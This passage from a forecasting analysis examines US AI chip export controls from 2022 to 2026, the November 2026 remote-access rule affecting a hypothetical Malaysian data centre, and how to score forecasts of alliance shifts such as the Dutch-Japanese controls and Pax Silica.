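| 8 December 2025 | Loosened: Trump allows H200 sales; rule follows in January | Partly | Yes | No | Press |
| 16 November 2026 | Tightened: remote access; licences for five more countries | Yes | Partly | No | House bill; press |

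All four moves under Joe Biden get a "yes" for timing, compared with one of the five under Trump. Biden's rules went through long consultations, which gave officials and companies more opportunities to leak them. The end of his term also put a deadline on the last two. The one under Trump was the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule. That rule had taken effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The administration had to decide by then, and BIS announced its decision two days before.

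The H20 case shows that inside information can be badly misleading. On 9 April 2025, press reports citing people familiar with the plan said the White House had backed away from restricting exports of the chip after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. That same day, the government told Nvidia about the new licence requirement. The anonymous sources may have accurately passed on what they had heard, but a client who trusted them would have been wrong.

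BIS also took smaller steps. It created a way to pre-approve foreign data centres so that exporters would not need a separate licence for each shipment (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export License Exception Expanded*). It made chip factories check their customers more carefully. In September 2025 it extended blacklisting to companies owned by listed firms, then suspended that rule for a year in November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls*, 2025). With the chip designers' extension and the May 2026 guidance, BIS took six smaller steps. Three, including the guidance, can be counted as tightening and three as loosening.

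### A base rate for the next six months

If moves happen at a steady rate of r a year and independently of each other, the chance of at least one within t years is:

chance = 1 − exp(−r × t)

The October 2022 controls opened the period, so counting them would inflate the rate. Without them, there were eight main moves in the 4.16 years to 5 December 2026, or about 1.9 a year. The chance of at least one move in six months is then 1 − exp(−1.92 × 0.5), or 62%. The same formula gives separate chances for tightening and loosening, which can add up to more than 62% because both can happen in the same six months.

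| Moves counted | Number | Any move within six months | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main moves since October 2022 | 8 | 62% | 45% | 30% |
| Main moves and smaller steps | 14 | 81% | 62% | 51% |
| Main moves since Trump's return | 5 | 74% | 41% | 55% |

The base rate is a fairly good guide to whether the controls will change. In October 2023, reporters expected BIS to update them at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The controls have since changed more often than that minimum, which would have implied only a 39% chance of a change in any six months.

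The base rate is much less useful for forecasting direction. Tightening accounts for five of the eight main moves over the whole period, so it looks more likely than loosening, but with so few cases its long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 91%. Since Trump's return, loosening looks more likely. A consultant could honestly use either period as the reference class, and the choice would reverse the advice given to a client.

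Predicting that each move will go in the same direction as the last would have been right six times out of eight, compared with five for always predicting tightening. That difference is too small to show that either rule is better. The first rule's two misses were the turning points, in May 2025 and November 2026, when a client most needed a forecast.

Clustering makes the formula less accurate. Five of the nine main moves came in the 32 weeks between December 2024 and July 2025, while three gaps lasted more than 11 months. About 56% of all six-month periods starting after 7 October 2022 and ending by 5 December 2026 contained a main move, slightly below the formula's 62%. The larger problem is that the moves in a cluster share causes, so eight moves provide less evidence than eight independent events would.

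Many of the moves are also linked in pairs, because the government reversed its own decisions. It dropped the diffusion rule after four months and the H20 restriction after three. It suspended the September 2025 rule on blacklisted companies' subsidiaries after six weeks, as part of a truce with China. It left three other tightening moves in place, those of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024.

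This suggests that the company in Johor should take seriously the possibility that Washington will also drop its licence requirement for Malaysia. But half is a poor estimate of the probability, because it is based on only six cases and the main aim of the November 2026 rule had broad support in Congress. Trump could also relax the requirement for Malaysia alone, since the countries on the list have different things to offer him.

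### What pointed to the November 2026 rule

The cloud loophole was older than the chip controls of October 2022. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Under the 2022 controls, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent one in a Malaysian data centre.

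Many people in Washington wanted export controls to cover remote access. Representative Michael Lawler introduced a bill to do this in 2025, and the House passed it. By late August 2026 officials were drafting a rule for the same purpose, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access*. A forecaster therefore had good reasons to predict that Washington would eventually restrict remote access.

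These reasons were little help in predicting when BIS would act. Anyone who predicted each October from 2022 to 2025 that BIS would close the loophole within a year would have been wrong four times. In August 2026, a sensible forecaster might have given an 80% chance that a rule would appear by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance that it would appear by the end of November 2026. Once the rule came out, the squared error would have been 0.04 for the first forecast and 0.64 for the second, although both came from the same understanding of American politics.

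The rule's content was also only partly predictable. Morrison Foerster wrote that the industry had generally anticipated some of the revisions but not others. The table compares its main parts with the public signals.

| Part of the rule | Public signal beforehand |
|---|---|
| Licence for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | House bill; reports of a draft by late August 2026 |
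| Licence for chips going to Malaysia and Thailand | Press reports in July 2025 of a draft covering both |
| Licence for chips going to Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil | Weaker: general concern about smuggling and rented chips |
| Formal end of the diffusion rule | BIS's announcement in May 2025 |

The country requirement was harder to predict, and it matters more to the company in Johor. If the company had followed the House bill and the August report, it might have turned away Chinese customers and considered itself safe. It would still need a licence, because the requirement applies to chips bound for Malaysia whatever the nationality of the customers renting them. The July 2025 reports warned of such a requirement, but 16 months passed before it arrived. By then, a client could reasonably have concluded that Washington had abandoned the idea.

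Whether a data centre needs a licence can also depend on details that no general forecast would include. The remote access control applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so a data centre crosses the threshold when it rents roughly 760 of them to Chinese companies. BIS counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the control by splitting 800 chips between two connected buildings.

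The rule makes some future moves easier to forecast. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lets the commerce secretary add countries to the five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. It also lists possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. A consultant could now estimate for a client how likely it is that a given country will be added, or a given consequence imposed, by a stated date.

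### Why it came in November

The US government had been investigating Megaspeed long before the scandal. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments quoted by ABC News. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singapore police inspected the company and interviewed the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang. Megaspeed has denied breaking export rules.

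Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November 2026, and Bessent criticised Commerce the next day. The rule went on file on 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, and took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That describes the timing fairly, but officials had started drafting the rule months earlier. Commerce was finalising it by the day Huang resigned, according to two people familiar with the process cited in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*. The article also noted that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The scandal most likely sped up a rule that was already in draft. Public evidence can't show whether the rule would otherwise have appeared in December 2026 or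 a year later.

The summit was a good reason to expect a delay. Washington had loosened or suspended controls during earlier dealings with Beijing, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to protect the relationship. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026), published the day before the rule went on file, reported that expectations of big changes from the Shenzhen meetings were low and that critics of China in Congress were using the scandal to push three bills with tighter export restrictions. At least for that week, the pressure for tighter controls outweighed the reasons for delay.

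The rule did not stop the summit. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that American officials had said Trump would not raise Nvidia with Xi and that the talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade deal. A forecaster who assumed that Washington had to choose between the rule and the meeting would have been wrong.

News reports differ on when the rule took effect, which matters for scoring forecasts. ABC News reported that it took effect immediately, on 16 November. Johnson wrote that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get licences. Under its own text, the rule took effect when it was published in the Federal Register on 19 November. The 90-day period applies to data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and ends on 17 February 2027. Some shipments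 already on their way had a separate 30-day grace period. A question about the company in Johor should therefore name the provision as well as the date.

### What insiders and a crowd could have added

On 9 November, prediction market traders thought Huang would probably keep his job (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now*). He resigned three days later. On the night of 22 November, traders gave him an 11% chance of returning, and within hours he was chief executive again (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang’s odds of returning at 11%*).

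The second forecast had a squared error of 0.79. Traders had put more than $11 million into three related contracts, but the odds changed only within minutes of Nvidia's announcement. Anyone who knew about the decision beforehand either did not trade or traded too little to move the price much. These two misses show that heavy trading can't make up for missing information, though they don't show that the markets were badly calibrated.

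The markets' failure to predict Huang's resignation and return also matters for forecasts of chip policy. Huang was perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington for selling American AI hardware to China, so his resignation was a reason to raise the probability of tighter controls, and his return was a reason to lower it again. Forecasters who foresaw neither event would have had to revise their policy forecasts twice in 11 days.

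Political risk firms' public forecasts were consistent with the rule but too general to help a data centre company much. RANE forecast flare-ups over technology restrictions without mentioning remote access or Malaysia. RAND's crowd forecasting question about broad new controls had expired at the end of 2025.

A well-connected analyst could have added the most by describing what the rule would contain. Someone who had seen the draft could have told the company in Johor in September that the rule would cover Malaysia whoever rented the chips, and that American companies would be exempt. The company could then have looked for an American partner or tried to bring its deliveries forward. Averaging a crowd's forecasts would not have produced those details if none of its members knew them.

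The analyst's advantage on timing would have been smaller and shorter-lived. At the main moves' rate of 1.2 a year, the chance of a tightening move in a given two weeks is about 4.5% before any news. Suppose a contact says in early November that Commerce is finalising a rule. If such tips are 30 times as common when a rule is two weeks away as when it is not, the odds rise from about 0.047 to 1.4, a probability of 59%. If they are only five times as common, because officials often say such things about rules that then stall, the probability is 19%.

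The value of the tip therefore depends on how often similar tips have proved right, which a client can't know unless the consultant keeps a record. It also depends on where the contact works. An analyst with friends at the Treasury might have heard for months that Megaspeed would soon be on the Entity List, while one with friends at Commerce might have heard the opposite. A crowd has an advantage because it can give some weight to both accounts.

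A crowd would also be better at estimating the starting probability from past moves and reversals. During the scandal, its members or a forecasting bot could have raised the probability of a rule as news came out on 8, 12 and 13 November. That would have given the company several days' notice, which was enough time to delay signing a loan but not to install thousands of chips.

The company could have used both the analyst and a crowd forecast at little extra cost. In September it could have asked the analyst which provisions were in the draft, then asked a crowd how likely each was to take effect by the end of the year.

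## Alliance realignments and slow change

Most alliance realignments are hard to date because several governments have to act before one is complete, and observers can still disagree about whether it has happened. The Dutch decision to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China similarly has at least four possible dates, spread over seven months of 2023. By contrast, BIS's licence rule for Malaysia has a single effective date in the Federal Register, 19 November 2026.

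### Four dates for one decision

The American chip controls of October 2022 depended on Japan and the Netherlands. Frick (2023) explained in *Will U.S. allies go along with new export controls on China?* that certain advanced chipmaking machines came only from those two countries and the United States. China could therefore have replaced some American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones. The three governments reached a deal on 27 January 2023 without announcing it, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. Both allies then had to change their own rules.

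| Step in 2023 | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Private deal with Washington | 27 January | 27 January |
| First public step | 8 March (letter to parliament) | 31 March (draft rule) |
| Final rule | 30 June | 23 May |
| Rule in force | 1 September | 23 July |

The Dutch dates for the final rule come from the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), and the Japanese dates come from Baker McKenzie's *Japanese government imposes additional controls on semiconductor related items* (2023).

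Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese export rule singled out China. The Dutch government called its measure "country-neutral", and Japan's draft covered exports to every destination, as the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2023) noted. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, did not mention China in her letter of 8 March, but the measure's purpose was to join the American effort against China, as VOA (2023) reported.

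The consultancy Oxford Analytica made a good early call. On 6 January 2023, it wrote in Emerald Expert Briefings' *Chipmaking countries squeezed by US-China rivalry* that Japan and the Netherlands were ready to adopt some of the American measures "in the coming weeks". Later that month the Dutch minister, Schreinemacher, said on television that her country might not follow the American restrictions, according to Silicon UK's *Dutch Minister Queries Compliance Over US Chinese Export Controls*. A client who trusted her statement over the briefing would have been wrong about the direction of Dutch policy. The briefing's timing is harder to judge, because the private deal came three weeks after it, the Dutch letter nearly nine weeks after and the Dutch rule 34 weeks after. The briefing also gave no probability, so its forecast can't be scored.

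The crowd on INFER, the forecasting platform that RAND later took over, did give probabilities. On 6 March it put the chance of a public announcement by the end of the month at 58% for the Netherlands and 57% for Japan. Schreinemacher made the Dutch announcement in her letter two days later, yet the crowd's figure for the Netherlands had fallen to 12% by the time the question closed. The crowd's Brier score across the question's four answers worsened from 0.11 on 6 March to 0.26 at the end.

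The RAND Forecasting Initiative gives no reason for the fall. The question asked whether countries would announce joining the American "chip export ban against China", so forecasters may have decided that a letter without the word "China" would not count. If so, they understood Dutch policy but misjudged how the organisers would resolve the question. Japan's draft came out on the last day that counted. If it had come out a day later, the answer for Japan might have been "no", even though the alliance would have been no different.

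The two probabilities were also not enough to calculate the chance that both allies would act, which was what mattered to a Chinese chipmaker. If the two decisions were independent, that chance was 0.57 × 0.58, or 33%. It could have been as high as 57% if the countries moved together, or as low as 15% if each tended to hold back when the other acted. Because the three governments had negotiated one deal, the chance was probably near the top of that range, but a reader had to know about the talks to work this out.

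### The Gulf's chips

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule put the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the countries whose purchases of advanced AI chips Washington would cap. On 13 May the US Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not enforce the rule, and two days later Trump and the Emirati president announced a plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. A forecaster who had treated the rule as settled US policy towards the Gulf would have missed this change. None of Eurasia Group's ten risk headings for 2025 concerned Gulf data centres.

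The announcement did not deliver any chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip needs about two kilowatts including cooling, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the power planned for the Abu Dhabi campus. A forecast that "the UAE will get American chips" would look right by the end of 2025, but it would take years to find out whether the campus would run on them at full size, as another forecast might predict.

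A country can buy American chips and keep its trade with China, so buying them doesn't prove that it has changed sides. The UAE took a more political step when it and Qatar became the eighth and ninth countries to join Pax Silica, an American-led coalition to secure AI supply chains, as the Hudson Institute (2026) noted in January.

### Counting the members of Pax Silica

The coalition's founding declaration had seven signatories in December 2025 and 25 by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the Washington think tank ITIF.

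Observers disagree on who founded Pax Silica. ITIF lists seven founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a Spanish analysis, add the Netherlands and the UAE. Yet IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reported the Netherlands as a new signatory in June 2026. Some governments probably attended the first summit without signing. Anyone writing a forecasting question on whether the Netherlands would join by the end of 2025 would need to specify which list counts.

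As with the chip rules, the direction of India's move was easier to predict than its timing. India was absent in December 2025, the American ambassador said in January that it would be invited, and it signed in February. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that India's accession was "not entirely unforeseen" but that few had expected it so soon.

Membership can also seem to shrink if one counts the signatories of a different document. On 15 November 2026, only ten countries signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration: the seven founders on ITIF's list plus Qatar, the UAE and India. The declaration sets up five working groups but creates no trade bans or treaty obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The difference between ten and 25 does not necessarily mean that the coalition is splitting, because the two documents contain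 different commitments and the other members may sign later.

For a company choosing where to build, the benefits of membership matter more than the number of members. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that the ten signatories agreed to treat the protection of AI supply chains as "a shared endeavour". Singapore was among them, yet within a day BIS had released the rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips bound for Singapore. A correct forecast in October that Singapore would move closer to Washington would have misled a client who took it to mean easier access to chips.

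### Turning "fracturing" into questions

Suppose a consultant tells the company in Johor that "the Western technology alliance is fracturing". The claim has no date, and neither "alliance" nor "fracturing" has a clear meaning. Foretell's researchers broke large questions like this into measurable ones, and the same can be done here. Each question below is about the situation on 31 December 2027.

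| Question | What decides it | Answer that suggests a fracture | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the Netherlands or Japan have repealed its 2023 licence requirement for chipmaking machines? | The two countries' official gazettes | Yes | Officials who grant licences more freely under the same rule |
| Will any country that had signed the Pax Silica Declaration by August 2026 have withdrawn? | Written notice from its government | Yes | Members that stay but do nothing |
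| Will the United States require a licence for advanced AI chips bound for Germany or the Netherlands? | Federal Register | Yes | Threats made in private talks |
| Will the EU have passed a law that bars American-owned cloud companies from some public contracts? | Official Journal of the EU | Yes | Ministries that change suppliers without a law |
| Will the EU's data centre capacity be at least 50% above its 2025 level? | A named industry survey, with a second as backup | Unclear | Who makes and controls the chips |

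Europe's drive for its own computing capacity is the hardest of these to interpret. In April 2025 the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. If European companies fill the new buildings with Nvidia chips, they will rely less on computers in America but just as much on American export policy. In June 2026 the Commission joined Pax Silica on behalf of the EU (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Europe can therefore build its own capacity and move closer to the United States at the same time.

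The survey needs a backup because statistics can disappear before a long forecast falls due. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into old long-range forecasts, lists this and imprecise wording among the reasons so many are impossible to check.

Even with good questions, someone must decide how many "yes" answers make a fracture. Take the first four and give them invented probabilities of 10%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If they are independent, the chance of at least one "yes" is:

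1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 46%

If the four events are independent, the chance of at least one is 46% and the chance of all four is about one in 6,700. If they are as closely linked as these probabilities allow, the chance of at least one falls to 30% and the chance of all four rises to 5%. So two consultants who agree on every individual question could still disagree about the chance of a "fracture". One could put it at 46% by counting any single event, and the other at almost zero by requiring all four.

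The questions also leave out part of what the consultant meant. Allied officials might trust each other less, share less intelligence or take longer to answer an American request, and no gazette would record it. The questions can also cover only the breaks their writers have already imagined. Adding "any other serious break" would cover the rest, but then someone would have to judge which breaks were serious.

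The meeting of Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 is a good test of this list. Their joint declaration looks like a realignment, but the meeting changed none of the five answers. The declaration covered United Nations reform, refined petroleum, the International Criminal Court and nuclear risks, and the meeting produced no agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). The list may be too narrow to capture a real shift, or the meeting may have mattered less than it seemed. Two weeks of evidence isn't enough to tell which.

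Eurasia Group put "Spheres of Influence", the idea that great powers will divide the world among themselves, on its list of red herrings for 2026. The declaration did not divide the world this way, so the forecast has been right so far. A question written in January on whether the three leaders would meet would have covered the surprise, but the answer would have been of little use to a chip buyer.

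### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Data centres and alliances last longer than the year that most forecasting tournaments cover. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on long horizons in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 2022, they scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

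The forecasters gave probabilities for changes within 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years they judged which of 21 countries or groups would openly declare that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions on whether borders would change or regions secede. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts if they had worked on the subject professionally. The researchers compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always gave the base rate. The table shows the Brier scores.

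| Subject | Years ahead | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In 25-year forecasts, nuclear experts had half the error score of the base-rate rule, even though the rule had the benefit of hindsight. They gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, but experts were no more accurate than non-experts.

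The nuclear result is impressive but rests on three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The same country also counts several times, because forecasters judged it over three horizons and sometimes in both years. The researchers asked for quick answers, about one country a minute, on a scale with steps of ten percentage points. Of these answers, 65% were zero. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, suggests that most of the questions may have been easier than those in other tournaments, or that the forecasters were unusually gifted, and guesses that both are partly true.

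Tetlock and colleagues think a few facts could explain much of the nuclear experts' success, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme, felt its survival was at stake, and would respond to reassurance or pressure. A similar checklist might work for technology alliances, though nobody has scored forecasts made with one. In 2023, for instance, Frick pointed to whether an ally had the political will and legal power to restrict exports.

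Realignments may also resemble border changes more than nuclear programmes. One government can decide to test a bomb, but changes to borders and alliances usually depend on the actions of at least two sides. If that is why experts had no edge in forecasting border changes, regional specialists may have little edge on alliances either. This is a guess, because the study did not test this explanation and coalitions like Pax Silica are too new to provide a base rate.

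One lesson does apply directly to the company in Johor. Small yearly risks add up over the life of a building:

chance over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)ᵀ

If there is a 4% chance each year that Malaysia falls out with Washington badly enough to lose access to U.S. chips, the chance over 15 years is 1 − 0.96¹⁵, or 46%. A consultant could correctly rate the risk "low" every January and still leave the client badly unprepared for the cumulative risk. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who saw at least a 10% risk over five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods.

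### What a firm might notice first

Firms have a better case on alliance realignments and slow change than on rules with specific dates, because a forecasting tournament can only score the questions its organisers think to ask. Oxford Analytica flagged the Dutch and Japanese controls 13 days before INFER opened its question. This was a modest advantage, since the governments had been negotiating for months and the press had covered the talks.

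Scenarios could help too. The company in Johor might have bought an option on a second site in Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia to protect against American controls on Malaysia. The November rule covered all of these countries, so the option would have lost much of its value on the same day as the original site. A regional analyst could have exposed this weakness without estimating a probability, by asking "What if Washington treats South-East Asia as one smuggling route?"

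But one good briefing doesn't establish reliability, and no published study has scored a political risk firm's forecasts of realignments. Eurasia Group's 2023 entry on the US-China technology dispute did not mention the Dutch and Japanese controls, though Oxford Analytica wrote about them the same month. In the same list, Eurasia Group predicted that the Atlantic alliance would "remain unified" in its support for Ukraine that year. This was broadly right, but a forecaster who assumed no change would have made the same prediction.

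Eurasia Group's warning for 2026 is harder to assess. The firm wrote that if Washington "overtly interferes" in European elections, the postwar alliance framework "could fracture". The warning can't be tested unless Washington interferes, and the firm did not say whether a presidential endorsement would count as overt interference or whether Washington would have to fund a party. Even if everyone agreed that Washington had overtly interfered, an intact alliance would not prove the warning wrong, because the firm wrote only that the framework "could" fracture.

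The same report was clearer about the Senate, where it rated a Democratic win "unlikely". EconoTimes reported that the Democrats won both chambers in November, so a client can count that forecast as a miss, though perhaps a small one. A comparable forecast about the alliance might give a 5% chance that a European NATO member will send formal notice of withdrawal within a year, if the American president publicly endorses a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election. It would cover much less than the original warning, but by the end of 2028 anyone could check whether the president had made an endorsement and whether a member had given notice.
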